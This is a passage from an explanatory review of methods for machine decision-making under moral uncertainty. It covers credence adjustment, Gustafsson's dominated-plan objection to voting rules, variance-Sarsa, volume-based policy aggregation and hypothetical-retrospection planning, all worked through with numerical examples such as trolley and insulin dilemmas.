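The robot starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. The feature is 0.1 for utilitarianism's evaluation of saving the insulin and 1 for everything else. For the insulin, multiplying each credence by its feature gives 0.06 and 0.4, or about 13% and 87% when rescaled to sum to 100%. For the patient, the credences remain 60% and 40%. A more cautious method uses the smaller of the credence and the feature instead of their product, which gives 20% and 80% for the insulin after rescaling.

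The robot then maximises expected choice-worthiness, using each action's own credences. Szabo and Modgil assign the insulin a value of 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, and the patient a value of 0 under utilitarianism and 3 under deontology. With the cautious method, the insulin scores 0.2 and the patient 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. The original credences give scores of 0.6 and 1.2, so the robot would have saved the patient without any adjustment.

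Szabo and Modgil also suggest lowering the credence in a rule-based theory in situations its rules were not designed for, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park where vehicles are banned. They give proofs and worked examples but no experiment.

Their main result is that adjusted credences can make the robot choose an action that every theory ranks below another. In the example, two-level utilitarianism replaces deontology. This theory applies rules where it has them and calculates consequences otherwise. The robot is now so slow that every utilitarian calculation gets a feature of 0.1, while the rule about saving the patient keeps a feature of 1.

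| | Credence for the insulin | Value of the insulin | Credence for the patient | Value of the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 60% | 1 | 13% | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 40% | 4 | 87% | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the insulin, but the robot saves the patient. This violates the Pareto condition, which variance voting satisfies. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same can happen with any adjustment method that lets the context produce any set of credences, if the robot combines the results by MEC.

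They don't regard this as a fault, and compare it to *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern found within separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a higher admission rate than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them had applied to departments that admitted few people. But the comparison arguably supports the Pareto condition. To find out whether Berkeley treated women worse, one should look within departments, and the equivalent here is to look within theories, where the insulin is the better option both times.

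The reversal also depends on an arbitrary zero point. In a constructed variant, subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values leaves its preferences unchanged, but the insulin then scores 1 and the patient 0. Under ordinary MEC, such a shift changes every action's total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The robot's slow processor also isn't evidence against utilitarianism. If the robot doubts its forecast about the blockade, it can lower the insulin's expected value under utilitarianism without changing its credences.

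### A loss under every theory

Johan Gustafsson found a fault that appears only across a whole plan, unlike the fault in the hospital case, which is visible in a single decision. In *In defence of my favourite theory*, Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) had argued that following the most credible theory leads to consistent choices over time. Gustafsson gave up that defence in 2022 because the rule can require a plan that is worse in expectation under every theory the agent takes seriously. The Borda count and variance voting can also require such a plan when they compare only the available options.

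In his Case Two, an agent has a credence of ½ in each of two theories. It knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but it doesn't know which one. When it finds out, its credence in the favoured theory will rise to ½ + ε, where 0 < ε < ¼. It will then choose between two options, up and down.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| News favours theory 1: up | 5 | 1 |
| News favours theory 1: down | 4 | 4 |
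| News favours theory 2: up | 1 | 5 |
| News favours theory 2: down | 4 | 4 |

Whatever the news, the favoured theory rates going up 1 point better than going down, and the other theory rates it 3 points worse. With only two options, the Borda count, variance voting and equalising the range all amount to a weighted majority vote, so the agent goes up. Under the Borda count, for example, going up scores (½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε and going down scores −2ε.

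To find what this plan is worth if theory 1 is true, we need the probability that the news favours theory 1 given that theory 1 is true. By the definition of conditional probability, this is

P(news for 1 | theory 1) = P(theory 1 | news for 1) × P(news for 1) / P(theory 1) = (½ + ε) × ½ / ½ = ½ + ε

The expected value under theory 1 of going up whatever the news is therefore

(½ + ε) × 5 + (½ − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε

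The value under theory 2 is the same by symmetry. Going down regardless of the news is worth 4 under both theories, which is more because ε is below ¼. If ε is 0.1, the agent gets 3.4 when it could have had 4.

The agent loses because it follows the news even when the news isn't reliable enough. Going up gains 1 if the news favours the true theory and loses 3 if it doesn't, so it gains on average only if the news is right more than three times out of four.

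Gustafsson concludes that the voting rules violate a principle he calls *theory-conditional plan dominance*. Under this principle, an agent should not follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value conditional on each theory in which the agent has some credence. The principle requires no common scale across theories, because it compares plans only within one theory at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* credits Andrew Sepielli with a related objection in 2013 to rules that equalise the range of each theory's values separately in each choice.

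The argument can be extended to Nash voting, which has the same problem in Case Two because the more credible theory always wins when an episode contains a single decision. Drawing a theory at random after the news reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. If ε is 0.1, the agent goes up 60% of the time, which is worth 3.64 under each theory.

### Separating the stakes from the news

Case Two has an odd feature, which Gustafsson acknowledges. The news about ethics also determines which choice the agent faces, and the theory that the news counts against always has more at stake. His Case Four removes this link by adding a random event that is independent of the news and determines the choice. The agent learns which theory the argument favours, and then, in effect, a fair coin decides the values of up and down:

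| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads: up | 7 | 1 |
| Heads: down | 6 | 6 |
| Tails: up | 1 | 7 |
| Tails: down | 6 | 6 |

If the news favours theory 1, the rules choose up after heads and down after tails. If it favours theory 2, they do the opposite. Under theory 1, this plan is worth

(½ + ε) × (½ × 7 + ½ × 6) + (½ − ε) × (½ × 6 + ½ × 1) = 5 + 3ε

and it is worth the same under theory 2. Always going down is worth 6 under both, so the rules lose whenever ε is below ⅓. The agent now faces the same choices with the same probabilities whichever theory the argument favours, and the only thing that depends on the news is its credences.

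### Deciding in advance

One reply is that the agent should choose a plan before the news arrives and stick to it, a policy called *resolute choice*. The table gives the expected value of each plan in Case Two when ε is 0.1, calculated from Gustafsson's values.

| If news favours theory 1 | If news favours theory 2 | Value under theory 1 | Value under theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 3.4 | 3.4 |
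| Up | Down | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Down | Up | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Down | Down | 4.0 | 4.0 |

No theory ranks the plan of going up both times first, so a resolute follower of My Favorite Theory never adopts it. Gustafsson objects that this agent has to ignore the new argument, which doesn't seem conscientious. He also sees no reason to privilege the time when the agent made the plan over later times.

The second objection is weaker for a machine than for a person, because deployment provides a natural starting point, but the first is no weaker. Ecoffet and Lehman made credences adjustable so that an agent could act on what its designer had learned, but a resolute agent would act as if its credences had not changed.

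A less drastic reply keeps the updated credences but has the Borda count score all the plans available at the start, instead of the two actions available after the news. In the table, going down both times ranks second under both theories and going up both times ranks third, so their Borda totals are 1 and −1 whatever the credences. After news for theory 1, the credences are 60% and 40%, so the plan of going up only after that news scores 3 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the opposite plan scores −0.6. Both scores are below 1, so the agent goes down. By symmetry, it also goes down after news for theory 2, as Gustafsson says it would under this version of the rule. But by the same arithmetic, it would go up both times if ε were above ⅙.

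The compromise of always going down also depends on the worse plan being on the ballot. If that plan were removed, the compromise would score 0 after news for theory 1, and going up only after that news would score 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. The agent would then go up after either kind of news, which is the plan that was removed.

This reply violates *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that the right choice now doesn't depend on options the agent can no longer reach. Once the news has favoured theory 1, the agent will never face the other choice, yet under this reply the values in that choice still affect what it should do. Someone who rejects consequentialism may think that past options can matter morally. Gustafsson avoids this complication by assuming that both theories are forms of consequentialism.

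### Which probabilities to use

One could also question the calculation's assumption that the news is more likely to favour theory 1 if theory 1 is true. An alternative is *imaging*, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1976. To suppose that theory 1 is true, the agent moves the probability of each possible world where it is false to the most similar world where it is true. The news is the same in both worlds, so each kind of news keeps a probability of one half. Imaging alone would not be enough to defend the voting rules, because going up both times in Case Two would then be worth 3 under each theory, still less than 4.

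Gustafsson answers that a dominance principle based on imaging would rule out MEC even if the theories had a perfect common scale. In his Case Three, the news raises the credence in one theory from a half to three quarters. Under the theory it favours, up is then worth 5 and down 2, while under the other, up is worth 1 and down 6. MEC requires going up, since the expected value of up is ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 1 = 4 and that of down is ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3. With imaging, going up both times is worth only ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3 under each theory, while going down both times is worth 4, so MEC would break the principle. With conditional probabilities, going up both times is worth 4 and going down both times is worth 3, so there is no conflict.

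The distinction affects how a designer should train an agent whose credences can change. In a constructed version of the guard problem, the agent has 55% credence in utilitarianism. If it lies, news will then move that credence to 65% or 45% with equal probability, and it will push in the first case but not in the second. A simulator that picks the news at random gives Sarsa an even mix of the two results, so lying is worth −3 under utilitarianism and −2.5 under deontology. If the scales are comparable, the credence-weighted total is −2.775, slightly worse than the −2.75 for walking away.

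But news that favours utilitarianism is more likely if utilitarianism is true. With probabilities conditional on each theory, lying is worth about −2.64 under utilitarianism and −2.06 under deontology, for a total of −2.375, so the agent should lie. The simulator has in effect used imaging instead. A designer can correct this by weighting each theory's choice-worthiness at each step by the agent's credences at that step, which also gives −2.375.

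### Fixed exchange rates

Gustafsson argues that no rule can solve the problem without comparing value across theories. Without such comparisons, the agent knows only, after the news, that there are two options, that two theories disagree about them, and that one theory is slightly more credible. He finds it hard to see how a conscientious agent could do anything but follow the more credible one. If the choice doesn't depend on options that are no longer available, the agent must therefore go up after either kind of news, which is the plan both theories reject.

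MEC avoids the problem as long as the agent keeps the same exchange rate between the theories' units throughout, even if that rate is wrong or there is no right one. In a constructed example, one unit under theory 1 counts for k units under theory 2, and ε is 0.1. If the news favours theory 1, going up gains 0.6k and loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the agent goes up only if k is above 2. If the news favours theory 2, going up gains 0.6 and loses 1.2k, so the agent goes up only if k is below ½. No fixed rate meets both conditions. If k is 3, the agent goes up after news for theory 1 and down after news for theory 2. This plan strongly favours theory 1, but it produces a gain under at least one theory.

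The voting rules fail because they change the exchange rate k between the theories from one decision to the next. After news favouring theory 1, the gap between the options is 1 under theory 1 and 3 under theory 2, so equalising the range or variance sets k at 3. After news favouring theory 2, it sets k at ⅓. Using these two rates together leads to a loss under both theories, even though each looks fair in its own decision.

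Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, had already proved a related result about a robot that serves two people with different beliefs. Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an equal split. A robot that gives their interests the same weights whatever colour it sees can't follow this plan.

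Suppose a robot acts for two people with different beliefs. If no other plan is better for one person without being worse for the other, the robot's plan must maximise a fixed weighted sum of the value each person expected from it at the start. To follow such a plan, the robot must shift weight towards the person whose beliefs better predicted its observations. The proof of this result allows the robot to choose between whole plans at random.

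Critch and Russell don't apply their result to ethical theories, but it carries over if probabilities conditional on each theory replace the two people's beliefs. News favouring theory 1 has probability ½ + ε given theory 1 and ½ − ε given theory 2. An ordinary update of the credences shifts weight between the theories in that proportion. So an agent that avoids every dominated plan, including random mixtures, must act as if it were maximising expected choice-worthiness with updated credences and fixed exchange rates between the theories. Even if its designer never chose those rates, they can be worked out from its behaviour, unless several rates fit equally well.

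This leaves open which rates to use, and Gustafsson doubts that there is a non-arbitrary answer. One proposal derives the rates from the agent's overall judgements about what to do under moral uncertainty. If those judgements satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and never go against a preference shared by every theory, they determine the rates. But many sets of judgements meet these conditions, and the choice between them seems just as arbitrary.

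Another proposal is that all moral theories measure value on one universal scale. Two versions of utilitarianism could then rank every option and gamble identically, but with everything mattering twice as much on the second. Gustafsson points out that the usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favor either version. An agent would have to divide its credence between them arbitrarily, and the division would affect its decisions in the same way as an arbitrary exchange rate.

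He nevertheless concludes that MEC may be the best approach available, because even arbitrary rates give an agent's choices a structure that prevents dominated plans. He also leaves open whether rationality requires certainty about ethics, which would remove the problem but not help anyone who is uncertain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abelard Podgorski argues that ignoring moral uncertainty can also lead to bad choices, because when an agent's beliefs about ethics and about facts depend on each other, a rule that ignores the ethical beliefs can recommend an act that is certain to be morally worse than another.

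### Variance-Sarsa and the missing choice

Gustafsson's argument against variance voting assumes that the agent rescales the theories' values separately in each choice. Variance-Sarsa instead averages the variances of those values over the states the agent visits. A purpose-built calculation shows that this can change the result.

In Case Two, a gap of 1 between two options gives a variance of 0.25, and a gap of 3 gives 2.25. After news for theory 1, the variance is 0.25 under theory 1 and 2.25 under theory 2, and after news for theory 2 it is the reverse. The agent faces each choice half the time, so both theories have an average variance of (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25 and get the same scale. The vote for up is then proportional to ½ + ε and the vote for down to 3(½ − ε), so the agent goes down after either kind of news whenever ε is below ¼. The agent avoids the dominated plan because averaging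 fixes the exchange rate between the theories.

This depends on which credences the variance network receives, a detail that Ecoffet and Lehman had no reason to consider. Their network receives the current credences and learns an average variance for each set. If a designer let the credences change during an episode and kept giving the network the latest values, then with ε at 0.1 it would receive 60% credence in theory 1 only after news favouring theory 1, and 40% only after news favouring theory 2. It would learn a separate scale for each choice, and the agent would go up both times. To avoid this, the designer would have to give the network the credences from the start of the episode. In Case Four, either input works, because the agent faces both heads and tails at each set of credences. The average variance is therefore 3.25 under both theories, and the agent always goes down.

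A similar difficulty arises when a designer changes the credences between episodes. The agent may then visit different states and so have different average variances, which would change the exchange rate. Gustafsson's guarantee covers only agents that keep the same rate.

Even when averaging works, it violates Decision-Tree Separability, because it makes the agent's choice depend on options it can no longer reach. Take the agent that goes down after news for theory 1, with ε at 0.1, and suppose the choice after news for theory 2 has no moral significance, so both options are worth 4 under both theories. The average variances are now 0.125 under theory 1 and 1.125 under theory 2, which makes theory 1's scale a third of theory 2's. As a result, the agent goes up after news for theory 1, although its credences and the values of the options it still has are the same as before.

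What the agent does at one choice also depends on how often it faces the other in training. With the original values and 60% credence in theory 1 at the first choice, the agent goes up there if the second choice makes up less than one eighth of training cases. Two agents with the same credences and options could therefore act differently if one trained in a simulator where the second choice was rare.

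## Voting once on whole policies, 2024 onwards

In Gustafsson's cases, voting on one decision at a time produces a plan that is worse under every theory. Separate votes can also miss a trade between the theories. In a constructed example, an agent makes two decisions, each between A and B. Theory 1 has 60% credence and favours A both times, while theory 2 has 40% and favours B both times. The first decision matters more under theory 1, and the second matters more under theory 2.

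If the agent takes a majority vote at each step, it chooses A twice. A single Borda vote on the four possible plans gives a different result:

| | A, then A | A, then B | B, then A | B, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (60%) | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Theory 2 (40%) | −3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Weighted total | 0.6 | 1 | −1 | −0.6 |

The policy of choosing A and then B wins, so each theory's preferred option is chosen in the decision that is more important according to that theory. But this compromise lasts only if the agent doesn't vote again. After the agent chooses A, theory 1 still has 60% of the vote, so A would win a new vote on the second decision. The agent therefore needs resolute choice to choose B as planned, and resolute choice is open to all the usual objections.

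Variance-Sarsa can make the same trade without any commitment. Suppose the more important decision is worth 3 under each theory and the other is worth 1. Both theories then have the same scale, and B wins the second vote by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to 0.6. But this method requires the sizes of the gaps, while the Borda ballot uses only rankings. The Borda result also depends on the ballot including the plan of B followed by A, which both theories rank below A followed by B. Without that plan, choosing A twice wins by 0.4 to 0.

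### The trouble with counting policies

A designer can't list every policy for a realistic problem, because each extra state with four actions multiplies the number of policies by four.

The count also depends on how the agent describes the problem. Suppose she can carry out "A, then B" in four ways that differ only in a detail that is irrelevant under both theories. If she counts these as four plans, each still scores 1, but the extra plans raise the score for choosing A twice to 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6 = 1.2, so the compromise loses.

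Such copies are normal in a Markov decision process, because a policy specifies an action for every state, including those the agent will never reach. If a policy never reaches five states with four actions each, 4⁵ = 1,024 policies produce the same behaviour.

MacAskill proposed his measure on options to solve this problem for the Borda count. In an interview, *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, he explained that drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking tea tomorrow at 3pm with his left hand. The idea is intuitive, but a learning agent needs a measure that a program can calculate.

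### Ranking a policy by volume

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, get such a measure from how a policy spends its time. A policy's *state-action occupancy* d(s, a) is the long-run share of steps at which the agent is in state s and takes action a. (A discounted version gives later steps less weight.) The policy's average value under theory i is then

Jᵢ = sum over all states and actions of d(s, a) × Wᵢ(s, a)

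Two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches have the same occupancy, so those copies disappear.

An occupancy is achievable if no share is negative, the shares add up to one, and the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so the achievable occupancies form a *polytope*, a flat-sided region like a polygon but usually with many more dimensions. Each point in it represents a policy, and most of these policies sometimes choose actions at random.

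A policy's rank under a theory can now be a share of volume instead of a place in a list:

Fᵢ(π) = volume of the policies that are no better than π under theory i ÷ total volume

This is also the probability that π is at least as good as a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope. Multiplying all of a theory's values by ten doesn't change it.

In the double trolley problem, a policy consists of three probabilities, for pushing, redirecting and doing nothing. The polytope is a triangle with the three pure actions at its corners. A constructed calculation with ten people on the main track gives these ranks:

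| | Push the man | Redirect onto two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Deontology | 0% | 75% | 100% |

With three options, the middle one's rank equals its distance from the worst option divided by the distance from worst to best. Under utilitarianism, this rank is (10 − 2)/(10 − 1) = 8/9.

The volume-based Borda rule adds up the voters' ranks. If the designer weights the ranks by credence and the credences are equal, redirecting scores 0.82 and each of the other actions scores 0.5. Redirecting beats every other policy, including random ones, when the credence in utilitarianism is between about 22% and 87%. This is almost the same range as under variance voting. Under the ordinary Borda count, redirecting is never the outright winner. The difference comes from the random policies, because a theory's ranking of gambles between pushing and doing nothing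 shows how close redirecting is to its best option.

Under *approval voting*, each theory gives one vote to every policy that it ranks at or above some threshold. At a threshold of 75%, both theories approve of redirecting. At 90%, no policy satisfies both, so the more credible theory decides alone.

The *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, lets x% of the voters veto x% of the alternatives. A group can block a policy if all its members prefer some region of policies to it, and that region's share of the volume is larger than one minus the group's share of the votes. The core contains every policy that no group can block. Utilitarianism ranks only 11% of the volume above redirecting, so it can block redirecting only if its credence is above 89%. Deontology ranks 25% of the volume above redirecting and needs a credence above 75%, so credence in utilitarianism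 must be below 25%. Redirecting is therefore in the core for any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 89%.

*Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) lists applications of Moulin's idea to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel. It also describes a family of rules between the veto core and one that gives more power to the majority. A designer would have to choose one of these rules.

*Quantile fairness* selects the policy whose lowest rank from any voter is as high as possible. A policy is q-quantile fair if its rank is at least q for every voter. In the double trolley problem, the agent would redirect about 94% of the time and otherwise do nothing, a policy with a rank of 78% under both theories.

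### What can be guaranteed and computed

Some policy has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for all the voters, however much they disagree. Alamdari and colleagues prove this using the polytope's *centroid*, its centre of mass. Branko Grünbaum showed in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

Their example of why no higher guarantee is possible seems to contain a small error. It has a single state, and each voter wants a different action. When there are many actions, dividing the time equally between them gives every voter a rank of about 63%, well above 37%. The example works if each voter instead objects to a different action, because the equal division then gives every voter a rank of about 37%.

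The centroid does not depend on anyone's preferences, so it is only a fallback. A program can do better by searching for the highest achievable q, testing each value with a linear program. It can also find a policy in the veto core. The voters take turns deleting the part of the polytope they like least, each removing an equal share of the volume, and the program picks a policy from what is left. If the voters were ethical theories, each theory's share would be its credence.

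The order of the turns can matter. With even credences in the double trolley problem, if utilitarianism goes first, the agent redirects about 75% of the time and otherwise does nothing. If deontology goes first, it redirects about 82% of the time and otherwise pushes the man. (These figures are constructed and assume that the theories delete their full shares.)

Other rules are harder to compute. Finding the policy that is best for the largest number of voters is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and even getting close to the highest number is hard. Approval voting is NP-hard for thresholds above 7/8, and the difficulty of the Borda rule is an open question. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation method that often works well in practice, though it can be slow in the worst case.

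The hardness results for approval concern large numbers of voters, so they matter less for ethical theories. With five theories there are only 32 possible groups of supporters, and a linear program can check whether any policy satisfies a given group. Calculating the volumes would still take a lot of computation in a large problem.

### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on an inspector who watches five warehouses and can visit at most one at a time. Each warehouse is normal, at risk or having an incident, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. A visit returns a warehouse to normal, and the others may get worse. Each voter cares about some warehouses and, for an incident there, loses between 100 and 250 points multiplied by a random factor that differs between voters.

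The results below are averages over ten random versions of the problem. Each voter's outcome runs from 0 for the worst achievable policy to 1 for the best. The Gini index measures inequality between the voters and is 0 when they all do equally well. *Nash welfare* is the geometric mean of their outcomes, so it is low if anyone does very badly.

| | Gini, 5 voters | Nash welfare, 5 voters | Gini, 10 voters | Nash welfare, 10 voters |
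|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Each voter cared about a different warehouse in the five-voter test and about a random selection of warehouses in the ten-voter test. Quantile fairness produced the most equal outcomes, and Borda came close although it isn't designed for equality. The difference in Nash welfare between them is about the size of the sampling error.

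The first two rules were bound to do badly because they used raw rewards and the voters' units were random. A fairer comparison would have been with a sum of rescaled rewards, as in variance voting, which also doesn't depend on the units. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether ranking policies by volume is better than rescaling.

To estimate the ranks, the researchers sampled 500,000 random policies for each version of the problem. This took up to two hours with 20 processes running in parallel, and each voting rule then took less than ten minutes to run. They think problems with more than thousands of states, actions or voters will need better algorithms.

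### From people to theories

The voters in *Policy Aggregation* are people with equal votes. MacAskill and colleagues compare credences to the weighted votes of member states in the European Council, and weighting votes by credence also works for volume-based Borda, approval voting and the veto core. It doesn't work for quantile fairness, which protects the worst-off voter and so would give a theory with 0.1% credence the same claim to a good rank as one with 99.9%. This violates proportional say.

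Alamdari and colleagues also expect that people could gain by misreporting their preferences under any reasonable rule of this kind, but this isn't a concern when the voters are ethical theories.

A more serious difficulty is that every voter needs a reward function, and all must share one discount factor. If a theory ranks only pure actions, it doesn't determine where random policies belong, so volume-based ranks can't be computed for it. Tarsney suggests that the one essential task of an ethical theory may be to divide options into permissible and impermissible ones. If he is right, approval voting might be the most widely usable of these rules, because a theory could approve exactly the policies it permits. But the theory would still need to classify policies with a small chance of breaking a rule.

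A Borda score measured by volume still depends on irrelevant options. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines the Borda score of a language model's response as the probability that people prefer it to a randomly drawn rival response, so the score depends on the distribution of rivals. Alamdari and colleagues draw rivals uniformly from the polytope. Adding an action changes the polytope and can therefore change the scores.

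The doomsday button is a good test of volume-based Borda. In a constructed calculation, an agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism uses this method in the classic trolley problem with ten people on the track. The agent always switches when there is no button, but with the button available it switches only about 31% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Most policies in the enlarged polytope press the button some of the time, so switching and doing nothing both rank near the top under both theories. The difference in rank between them shrinks more under utilitarianism because doomsday is so much worse under that theory.

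Duplicate actions can also change the result. Suppose two theories disagree about whether to flick a switch. Under quantile fairness, the agent flicks it half the time. If the designer lists flicking it left and flicking it right as separate actions, the polytope changes from a line to a triangle, and the agent flicks the switch about 71% of the time. Representing policies by their occupancies removes duplicates that differ only in unvisited states, but not duplicates of an action the agent can take.

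A vote on whole policies can avoid volumes. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats writing a text, one word or part of a word at a time, as a Markov decision process, and chooses the policy with the highest Nash welfare. In a test with three choices at each of four steps, this policy was in the *core*, meaning roughly that no group could do better with its proportional share of the decision. Neither the policy with the highest total value nor a uniformly random one was in the core. But Nash welfare is a product of values, which needs a zero point, so applying this rule to ethical theories would bring back Nash bargaining's problem of choosing a disagreement point.

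### Judging a policy by how it might turn out

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) compares whole policies without credences or a vote. Its method comes from *hypothetical retrospection*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's proposal to judge a decision by imagining how it would look afterwards, for every important way it could turn out.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) applied hypothetical retrospection to single choices in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*. They illustrate it with a case of Hansson's, in which you can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. You should toss the coin, because even if you lose, you can defend the decision on the grounds that the chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple, whereas if you take the apple, you can't defend having passed up that chance.

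The 2025 planner works on a *multi-moral Markov decision process*, which has a list of theories instead of a reward function. For each theory, the planner records whatever is relevant under that theory, which can be a number, such as total welfare, or a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the agent has broken the law. The planner can therefore include an absolute rule that has no natural reward function.

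For every policy, the planner lists the possible *histories*, or complete courses of events, with their probabilities. A theory counts against a policy in a given history if two things are true:

1. Some other policy could have led to a history that is better under the theory.
2. That other policy also had better prospects under the theory at the start.

Under the second condition, bad luck does not count against a policy. The planner adds up the probabilities of the histories that do count against the policy under each theory. This total is the policy's *non-acceptability*, and the planner chooses the policy with the lowest total.

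The designer can also rank the theories *lexicographically*, so that a higher theory takes absolute priority over a lower one. If a higher theory favours one policy over another, a lower theory's preference for the other doesn't count as an objection. Theories can share a rank, but the designer can't use ranks to express that one theory is 60% likely and another 40%.

### The lost insulin

Kolker and colleagues use a dilemma from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to take it. In the simple version, a delivery will arrive in two hours, and each hour of waiting carries a 60% chance of death, so Hal has a 0.4² = 16% chance of surviving if he waits. If he takes Carla's insulin at once, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15%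 chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die.

If each death counts as −10 under utilitarianism, stealing is worth −5 and waiting is worth −8.4. Adding a rule of equal rank that forbids any chance of theft changes the result. In a constructed calculation, utilitarianism counts against waiting in the 84% of cases where Hal dies, and the rule counts against stealing in every case. The totals are 0.84 against waiting, 1 against stealing, and 1.16 against waiting an hour and then stealing, so Hal should wait. He should also wait if the rule ranks higher, but steal if utilitarianism does. A strict ranking settles the matter even if the options differ only slightly under the higher theory.

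Without credences, the result can also depend on how the designer divides up the theories, which is an old problem. If the designer splits utilitarianism into two versions that agree about this case, and gives both the same rank as the rule, the total for waiting doubles to 1.68. Hal should then steal, even though nobody has become more confident in utilitarianism.

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a longer version. The delivery is 200 minutes away, time passes in ten-minute steps, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step without insulin. If he goes to Carla's house, he has a 20% chance of arrest. Carla has a 10% chance of dying at each step if Hal takes her insulin. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

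When these two theories had equal rank, the planner chose stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. When Carla's welfare ranked first, it chose waiting at home. The objections to stealing must come from the theory about Carla, whose chance of dying if Hal steals is about 11%, because non-acceptability falls to zero when Hal's welfare ranks first. The paper suggests instead that the 0.109 comes from cases where Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but the second condition excuses those cases if no other policy gave Hal a better chance.

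Adding the absolute rule against stealing at equal rank raised the total by 0.128 to 0.237, and the planner still chose stealing. The increase equals 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, the probability that Hal survives two steps and avoids arrest. The rule counts against the policy only when Hal lives long enough to steal. In the simple version, where the stealing policy always leads to theft, the same rule was enough to stop him. So a rule meant to forbid any chance of theft has less influence when the theft is less likely to succeed.

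Under a milder rule that allows theft if Hal compensates Carla, the planner had him leave the larger of two sums, which covers the cost of the insulin 70% of the time. The total was then 0.147, which matches the same arithmetic (0.109 + 0.3 × 0.128 ≈ 0.147).

The planner can also handle goals unrelated to ethics. The designer sets a budget that limits how much an ethical policy may set back these goals. Without one, a company's investment system could donate to charity until the company went bankrupt. When given a budget in the insulin case, the planner chose an intermediate policy, the best one for Carla that the budget allowed.

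The problem has 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner took between 52 and 77 milliseconds in each run on a 2020 laptop. It first searched for the policies that no other policy beat on every consideration, then compared their histories. There were eight such policies without the budget and four with it. The planner considered only policies that never choose at random, because Kolker and colleagues think randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. The number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the task, so they recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.
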